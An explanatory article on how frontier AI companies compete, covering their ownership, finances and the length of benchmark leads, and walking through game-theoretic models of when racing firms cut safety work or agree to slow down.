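# How frontier AI developers behave under competitive and geopolitical pressure

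## What do frontier AI developers compete for, and what makes it a race?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. There are few of them, nearly all in the United States and China, and they sell similar general-purpose models that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Several of their leaders consider the technology dangerous. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all said that development needs to slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The report listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Donald Trump as obstacles.

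Competition becomes a race when being first or ahead brings rewards, so that each developer benefits from moving faster than it would alone. How well this describes frontier AI developers depends on what they need, how long a lead lasts and what the leader gains from it.

### The companies and who controls them

OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in late 2022, began as a non-profit organisation. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has appointed the board of the commercial company, in which Microsoft holds a large stake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers. They left because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

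Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but public investors can't outvote its founders on general shareholder matters or replace most of its directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board.

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a division of Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly listed, but its founders hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg also holds most of the votes at Meta, which makes the Muse models. Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, has merged with his rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion on the stock market in June 2026. The leading Chinese developers are Alibaba, a listed technology group that makes the Qwen models, and three younger companies: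 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

Some of these competitors also invest in, supply or buy from one another. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the two cloud companies' projected stakes in Anthropic, which generally carry no votes. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and owns part of it. Meta is one of Anthropic's largest customers.

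### What they need and what it costs

A frontier AI developer needs computing power most. It must pay for chips and data centres before the model trained on them earns anything, so it needs capital. Investors supply capital to companies with growing sales, so it also needs customers. It competes for the few thousand people who know how to build these systems, and it needs a government that lets it hire them, buy chips and sell its models.

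Government goodwill also matters to AI developers. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction, but Amodei refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had previously kept for foreign adversaries, as WGCU reports. Immigration policy matters too, because American companies use H-1B visas to hire skilled foreigners. A White House proclamation of September 2025 put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for these visas, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

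The sums are very large, but some are more reliable than others. Anthropic's figures below come from its share-offering documents, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Quarterly figures in such documents are usually unaudited. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from investor briefings and unnamed people, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). However, OpenAI's finance chief confirmed the company's valuation in an interview, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026). "Annualised revenue" means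 recent sales scaled up to a full year, rather than a year's actual sales.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter | $10 billion, up nearly 50% | The Straits Times, one unnamed person |
| Operating result, same quarter | Loss of $567 million | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares | Interfax-Ukraine, unaudited |
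| Annualised revenue | $81 billion at the end of October | About $50 billion at the end of November | EconoTimes, unaudited |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting options and restricted stock | $1.25 trillion | Journal du Net, confirmed by the finance chief |
| Capital raised in November | $107.3 billion, including $26 billion placed privately | $15 billion | Interfax-Ukraine, citing unnamed sources |

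The two revenue columns are not strictly comparable because the companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Even so, the table shows how much OpenAI depends on outside money. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It has also put off its own share offering until 2027. In October it told investors that annualised revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The November figure was flat compared with two months earlier.

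Frontier AI developers have committed to spending far more than their current sales. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, about eleven times its annualised revenue in October. OpenAI's current and planned commitments amount to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. A company with obligations this large still has to pay them if it falls a year behind and loses customers to a rival. Smaller rivals are also raising money. Nairametrics reported in October that DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion funding round.

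### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Those 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest any of them held it was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

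The leading model changes more often than the leading company. OpenAI made six of the seven record-setting models that Epoch AI lists between September 2024 and October 2025. The company in front changed only twice in that period: Google DeepMind took the lead in March 2025, and OpenAI regained it in April. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* overstates the turnover among companies by describing the lead as having "changed hands 17 times".

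Some changes at the top also rest on tiny differences in score, because Epoch AI counts even the smallest increase. In its data from June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00. Each score had an uncertainty range more than eleven points wide, so nobody could say with confidence which model was better.

Short leads give a leading developer reasons both for and against pausing. A two-month pause would last longer than the median stay in first place, so the developer could lose its lead by pausing. But it will probably lose the lead soon anyway, so there is less reason to take big risks to keep it.

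### Why being first may pay more than being second

Business customers pay for better models and can move when a better one appears. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, then regained momentum with new models, price cuts and more capable agents. Investors also favor companies at the frontier. Peter Singlehurst of the fund manager Baillie Gifford, which put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before its share offering, told reporters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". He has a large stake in being right, but when investors share this belief it partly fulfills itself, because the company they expect to lead gets the money to buy the next round of computing power.

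Being ahead also gives a developer influence over the rules for AI development. When Amodei proposed that leading developers agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs in one country would be setting those standards and limits. Developers that worry about safety cite this influence as a reason to stay ahead.

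The strongest reason to expect a lasting advantage is that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose a model makes research 50% faster, and developer A has it two months before developer B. In those two months, A does work that would have taken three months at the old pace. When B gets its own version, it is three months of work behind instead of two. But it is still only two months behind on the calendar if it can follow the same path. The lead becomes permanent only if A can use the wider gap to stop B from following, for instance by taking the customers and capital B needs.

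So far no developer has taken the whole market. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A buyer who can wait a few months can get a model close to the frontier without paying the leader. In a Capgemini study cited by Khaleej Times, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use open-weight models more over the next year. Meta has been looking for ways to rely less on Anthropic's models as it builds its own.

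The developer with the top-scoring model doesn't necessarily earn the most revenue. OpenAI had the leading model on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, but Anthropic reported more revenue than OpenAI for that quarter and the next. IBTimes Australia points out that no developer has defined "winning" in a filing. It could mean setting a benchmark record, having a large customer base or making a profit, which are different goals.

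This is good evidence that the market has not been winner-takes-all so far. It is weaker evidence about the future, because it covers years before AI could do much AI research on its own. Companies can also race without the winner taking everything, as long as being ahead is valuable enough to make each of them hurry.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can make the question of how much is "enough" exact. In the table, two developers, A and B, each either hold back, doing their safety work and moving more slowly, or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units.

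| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, even though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

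The reward for racing past a careful rival could fall from 5 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same, for example if the rival catches up within weeks or customers distrust a rushed product.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is now A's best reply to a rival that holds back (3 against 2), and racing is still its best reply to a rival that races (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Each developer would rather hold back if the other does, but may race if it doubts that the other will.

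How much A must trust B depends on the reward for racing alone. If A believes B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back gives A an average of 3*p*, while racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one half. If the reward for racing alone were 2.5 instead of 2, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure of B. As that reward approaches 3, A must be almost certain, and above 3 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of trust is enough.

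The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, each developer needs assurance that the other is holding back, through means such as inspections or shared test results. If the assurance is good, penalties are unnecessary. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance doesn't prevent racing, because a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 2 by racing, so the payoffs have to change. A fine of 2.5 on any developer that races would be enough. Racing would then earn 2.5 against a careful rival and −1.5 against a racing one, less than holding back in both cases. Repeated dealings over years can have a similar effect if a developer that races today expects its rivals to retaliate.

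Amodei's proposals of September 2026 included remedies of both kinds. He wanted outside evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" to each company, and Altman agreed to match Anthropic's commitment to admit them. In a stag hunt, this access could give companies the assurance they need about each other, as long as rivals can learn what the evaluators find. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that the arrangement would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their measures. Amodei also wanted governments to help set limits on the rate of progress, which could change the payoffs if the limits carried penalties.

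Developers may have different payoffs, and one that values being first highly enough can lead another to race when it would have preferred that both hold back. Suppose A has the stag-hunt payoffs, so it prefers to hold back if its rival does, while B values being first at 5. B races whatever A does. A knows this and would get 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it races too.

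## When do models of the race predict that firms will cut safety?

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt give each developer only two choices, to hold back or to race. In practice, developers decide how much safety work to do, and each extra week of testing slows them down somewhat. Other models treat safety as a matter of degree. In most of them, firms cut safety when a close rival could overtake them and when losing to that rival would leave them much worse off.

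### How much safety can a leader afford?

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, meaning its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

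A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For a company, enmity mostly measures how much it loses by coming second, rather than its hostility toward rivals.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader A, its closest rival B, and A's lead in capability Δ. If A chooses safety *s*, B can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. B would then get almost *s* − Δ, since that is its chance of success. If B lets A win, B gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

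*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So A can't choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without giving B a reason to overtake it. A has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning and would only raise its own risk of disaster. A therefore sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, A's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, B would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting A win gives B half of 0.4, which is the same payoff, so B gains nothing by overtaking. If A chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and expect a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from letting A win. Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving enmity to 0.25 would double A's safety level to 0.8.

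The leader in this model cuts safety because a rival is close behind, not because it is reckless. Short leads, like those in Epoch AI's data, are therefore dangerous in the model. But the model measures a lead by how much safety a rival must give up to close it, and nobody knows how to convert weeks or benchmark points into that unit. We can use the formula to judge which of two situations is more dangerous, but not to estimate the chance of disaster in 2026.

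### Why more rivals and better information can raise the danger

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. A high μ means that skill and resources matter much more than cutting corners. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is 1, that gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding teams therefore shrinks the leader's average lead, and the leader takes fewer precautions as a result.

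More teams also raise the danger when nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *es* to it. The added risk lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*, because its safety level affects the outcome only if it wins. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), again with a cap of 1. With five teams, each team's safety level affects the outcome one time in five, rather than one in two with two teams, so each has less reason to be careful.

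In an intermediate case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Weak teams then cut safety most, because they need to in order to win. Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Weight of capability (μ) and enmity (*e*) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
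| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that information chooses a single moderate level of safety, while a team that learns it is weak, or only just behind, has a reason to take more risk.

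Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own depends on the case. If they know both, the danger comes from the top two teams being close in capability. If they know only their own, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only if all the teams are weak. That is unlikely when capability matters a lot, and it becomes less likely as more teams join. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five therefore lowers the risk from 3% to 1% when teams know only their own capability, but raises it from 10% to 22% when they also know their rivals'.

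This result looks like a weak argument for AI developers to keep their progress secret. The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, but AI development involves a good deal of luck. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck play a part in a race between two teams. When the teams learn about each other's progress, they cut corners if they are close together and compete less if they are far apart. Emery and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads nearly always decide the race. When luck matters more, openness makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

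*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities, so labs have their rivals' results rather than just knowing how far those rivals have got. In this model, no lab can get ahead, so the labs slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together. Real releases are late and incomplete, and Gan notes that they also reach foreign rivals.

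### Why a firm may race when success is a bad bet

In Armstrong's model, a team gives up speed directly by being careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides limited resources, such as computing power and staff, between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Safety lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts everyone.

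When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. With enough firms, the danger is so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a firm that stays out would suffer any catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

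In an invented example, success is worth 10 to the firm that achieves it and nothing to its rival. Each firm loses 20 in a disaster, whoever causes it, and the chance of disaster is 40% whichever firm builds AGI first. A firm racing alone expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so it would do better not to race. If its rival is racing and it stays out, it cannot win but still risks the disaster, so it expects −0.4 × 20, or −8. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, it gains half of 0.6 × 10, which raises its expected payoff to −5.

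| | Rival stays out | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays out** | 0 | −8 |
| **Firm races** | −2 | −5 |

The firm joins the race because −5 is better than −8. Staying out would become the better choice only if the firm's entry raised the chance of disaster from 40% to almost 52%. But if the rival stayed out, the firm would too. With these numbers the game is a stag hunt, and assurance that the rival would stay out would be enough to prevent the race.

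The firm loses 8 on average from the disaster whether it races or not, so that loss doesn't affect its decision. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, finds the same thing in a model of when to deploy AGI, with the United States and China as the main case. Tan's remedy is a penalty that falls only on whoever causes the disaster. In the example, joining the race gains the firm 3 but carries a 20% chance that it causes the disaster, so a penalty above 15 would keep it out.

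Executives who warn about AI and build it anyway may therefore believe their warnings and still be making the best choice open to them. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm can call for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because they would free it from having to match its rivals' speed. The model doesn't show that executives actually think this way, and a firm that expected to profit from AGI would also race.

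### Why extra resources can help or harm

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. If it does, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Below the critical number, they make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra money or computing power into safety.

A plausible explanation for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result is how much a firm benefits from AGI arriving sooner or later. A firm that expects to gain from AGI and is already moving fast gets little from arriving even sooner, so it can spend more on safety. Above the critical number, each firm would rather AGI came later, so it benefits from going slowly because that delays a bad bet. When its rivals have more resources, they will reach AGI soon whatever it does. Going slowly then delays AGI less, so the firm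 spends more on speed.

Limits on chips could therefore backfire in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability. That would concentrate influence, a drawback that the model doesn't include and that Aidan Gomez raised against Amodei's proposals. Dziuda and coauthors also see a case for a government AI project that puts safety before speed, which could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

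### What a promise to go slower does to rivals

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, because they can then get ahead without cutting so many corners. All of them can end up better off.

Under Armstrong's payoffs, a binding commitment to safety could greatly reduce the chance of disaster. Suppose there are two teams, A and B, enmity is 0.5, and A's lead is only 0.1. If they choose their safety levels at the same time, A wins with a level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If A can instead bind itself to total safety before B chooses, B wins with a level just under 0.9 and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster falls to about 10%. A loses the race, but its expected payoff is about 0.45 (half of 0.9), compared with 0.2 when it won.

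The promise has to be one that A can't take back when B pulls ahead. It also works less well when there are more than two serious competitors, as there are in frontier AI, because B may still have to race against a third. In Gan's model of three labs, when one adopts the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a rule binding all three would provide. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided and don't always reinforce one lab's restraint.

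### How much the results depend on their assumptions

In each of these models, the developer that comes first wins one big prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and so far no developer has taken the whole market. If winners leave more for losers, enmity is lower and safety is higher.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model an agreement in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner of the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, must give half its prize to causes that every firm values as much as winning. That halves effective enmity to 0.25, so the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If the firms like those causes less, and see a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, safety rises only to 0.64. Bova and colleagues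 suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives anything away alone. They also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

Gan tries to measure how much of the danger comes from competing for the prize and how much from each lab ignoring the risk it creates for others. In the main case, racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, against 4.1% under a common rule on speed. Ending competition for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap if it is the first change, and less if the labs first take full account of the shared risk. The average over the two orders is 65%. These figures illustrate a scenario and can't show that real labs race this hard. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the labs in the model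 put half their computing power into research.

Armstrong's model also simplifies the trade-off between speed and safety by assuming that each unit of safety always reduces speed by the same amount. In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that also protects later, stronger models. A year of safety research at the starting rate cuts the danger at each later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down helps because it gives this knowledge time to build up. Without such learning, a slower pace could add risk, since people would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer. Doing more safety research without slowing down helps less in this model. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

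Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing team's AI could be dangerous too, and Emery and colleagues find that this possibility makes the race riskier, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners on safety. When safety depends on the teams' combined efforts, each team is also tempted to leave the work to the others.

Finally, the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and never see what their rivals do next, whereas real developers can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by letting firms choose when to stop, and experiments do so by having people choose between Safe and Unsafe moves over many rounds. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may launch too early to gain the advantage of being first, but may also wait to learn from a rival's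 experience. A premature launch is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, which is worrying because frontier developers' models do much the same things.

### When customers and liability reward safety

In all these models of the race, safety slows a firm down and wins it no customers. But many businesses have reason to value safety. A bank or hospital doesn't want an AI model that gives its customers or patients false advice, and may pay more for one it can trust.

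*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agencies then lose reputation or pay penalties. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce these mistakes by collecting more data for safety training.

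Competition leads each agency to invest more in safety than it would if they all acted together to maximise their joint profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Suppose five agencies offer moderately similar services, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. If the agencies do some of the safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas give a total amount of safety data about 50% above the level that would maximise joint profits.

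Even here, adding agencies reduces each one's profits and can lower the total spent on safety. The provider may also spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit its safety work brings to customers. If fines for accidents double the part of accident costs that training can prevent, the agencies' target for safety data rises by about 41% under the same assumptions. Minimum safety standards also raise investment, although very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

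Tsoy reaches a different answer from the race models partly because the question is different. The competitors are businesses that use an AI system, and in the main model only one developer makes it. Safety training improves the product without delaying it, so no one gains by skipping it to be first. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. Both kinds of model can therefore be right about the same company. It might work hard to stop its chatbot insulting customers but rush tests for dangers that no customer has yet seen.

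Liability similarly works best for harm that a court can measure and a company can pay for. In the invented example, a penalty above 15 was enough to keep the firm out of the race, but nobody could collect it after a disaster that destroyed the firm and the court. A government would have to charge for the risk beforehand, perhaps through compulsory insurance or fines for failing safety tests. Setting the charge would require estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

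## When can rival firms slow down without being forced to?

Governments have to impose fines and compulsory insurance, but firms also have their own reason to be careful, because a disaster that destroyed the industry would end their profits. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when this motive is enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up.

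### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so two years at full speed add two units. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle at the time. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, safety work takes two years to catch up with one year of full-speed development.

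There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the risk at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety work catches up.

Before any disaster, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

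Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where both firms stand:

- Tied firms develop at full speed below the threshold, and at speed *g* once they reach it.
- If tied firms are a little above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would cost them too much.
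- A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader decides when to stop racing and wait.

### When pacing is an equilibrium

Fudenberg and Koh summarize the risk as an effective disaster rate, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which may rise. Two cutoffs then determine which strategies are equilibria.

| Effective disaster rate | What can be an equilibrium |
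|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing. Firms tied at the threshold can't keep pacing forever |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff comes from what a firm can get by racing alone. Suppose both firms are at the threshold and A starts racing for good. A then sets the frontier alone, so it faces the same risk as if both firms were racing. It earns at least as much as it would then, because a slower rival takes less of its business. So if racing together is worth more to A than pacing together, A will abandon any slowdown.

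For the upper cutoff, suppose a leader at the threshold faces a rival that never slows down. If the leader holds its speed to *g* for a short time, it gives up profit at a rate of (1 − *g*)α but avoids the disaster rate. The leader does better by slowing down if the disaster rate is higher than that rate of lost profit, even though the rival gains ground. This works only for a leader, because if one firm slows down when the two are tied, the other still pushes the frontier forward and the risk stays the same.

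Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader waits and its rival catches up but keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If it expects the rival to pace after catching up, it does better to wait.

### A worked example

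Suppose firms discount future profits at 10% a year, profits grow by 5% a year when both race (so α − β is 0.05), and *g* is 0.5. Suppose also that the disaster rate is the same at any distance above the threshold.

If both firms pace, their profits grow 2.5% a year with no risk of disaster. At a 10% discount rate, those profits are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3 times current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow 5% a year, but the disaster rate λ reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so they are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + λ) times current yearly profit.

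| Yearly disaster rate | Value if both race | Value if both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.025 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

The table compares what each firm gets if both race with what it gets if both pace. It does not by itself show which behaviour is an equilibrium, because that depends on what a firm would gain by changing only its own choice.

The lower cutoff is 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, which is also the disaster rate at which the joint payoffs are equal. The upper cutoff requires a separate value for α. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.03, the upper cutoff is 0.04, so racing is not an equilibrium at a disaster rate of 0.05. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.10, the firms' profits grow just as fast when both race, but each firm's progress hurts the other more. The upper cutoff rises to 0.075, so at a disaster rate of 0.05 the firms might either race or pace.

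Firms give up less by pacing when safety research is faster. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first cutoff from 0.025 to 0.01. But if risk grows in proportion to the gap, racing can be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can. Patience also favors pacing when the risk grows, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

Delay makes a slowdown harder. Tied firms that have already passed the threshold must wait for safety to catch up while still exposed to the risk. The model's formulas imply that a joint pause is better than racing if it lasts less than about 4.6 years at a disaster rate of 0.05, or less than about 15 months at a rate of 0.03.

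Firms that restrain themselves do so to protect their profits. In the example, they would race at a disaster rate of 0.02 a year, or an 18% chance of disaster over ten years. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh also find that, when a firm's own progress is profitable enough, there are equilibria in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing safely.

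Threats can't sustain pacing when the risk is low. Two firms could agree to pace until either one stops, and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh find that this works only if each firm would rather pace together than race together at every level of capability the firms will reach, because otherwise the threatened race is not a punishment.

The model also assumes that both firms share the same estimate of the risk and know exactly where the threshold is. Nobody can measure the risk or the threshold for frontier AI. In the example, a developer that puts the yearly disaster rate at 1% would race even if its rival puts it at 5%.

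### Why hidden progress makes cheating more attractive

Under the assumptions so far, each firm can see its rival's capability immediately. In practice, developers have new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, the time between when a firm has a capability internally and when its rival can see it.

Suppose both firms are pacing, and each will race permanently if it sees the other speed up. A firm that cheats can develop at full speed until its rival notices, which gives it a lead equal to the detection lag times (1 − *g*), where *g* is the safety speed. Both firms then race at the same speed, so the rival never closes the gap. With a detection lag of six months and a safety speed of 0.5, the lead is three months of full-speed development.

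Pacing fails below the lower cutoff and can last above the upper one, whatever the lag. Between the cutoffs, with a flat disaster rate, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. With α at 0.15 and β at 0.10, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about three months for a disaster rate of 0.026, 16 months for 0.03 and eight years for 0.05. Stronger rivalry shortens the maximum lag. Raising α to 0.25 and β to 0.20 cuts it from 16 months to eight at a disaster rate of 0.03. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms have little to gain from pacing.

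The permanent lead is a strong assumption, since followers have so far caught up within months. If followers can still catch up, firms gain less by cheating and can tolerate a longer lag. But if AI speeds up AI research, a lead could grow before anyone sees it.

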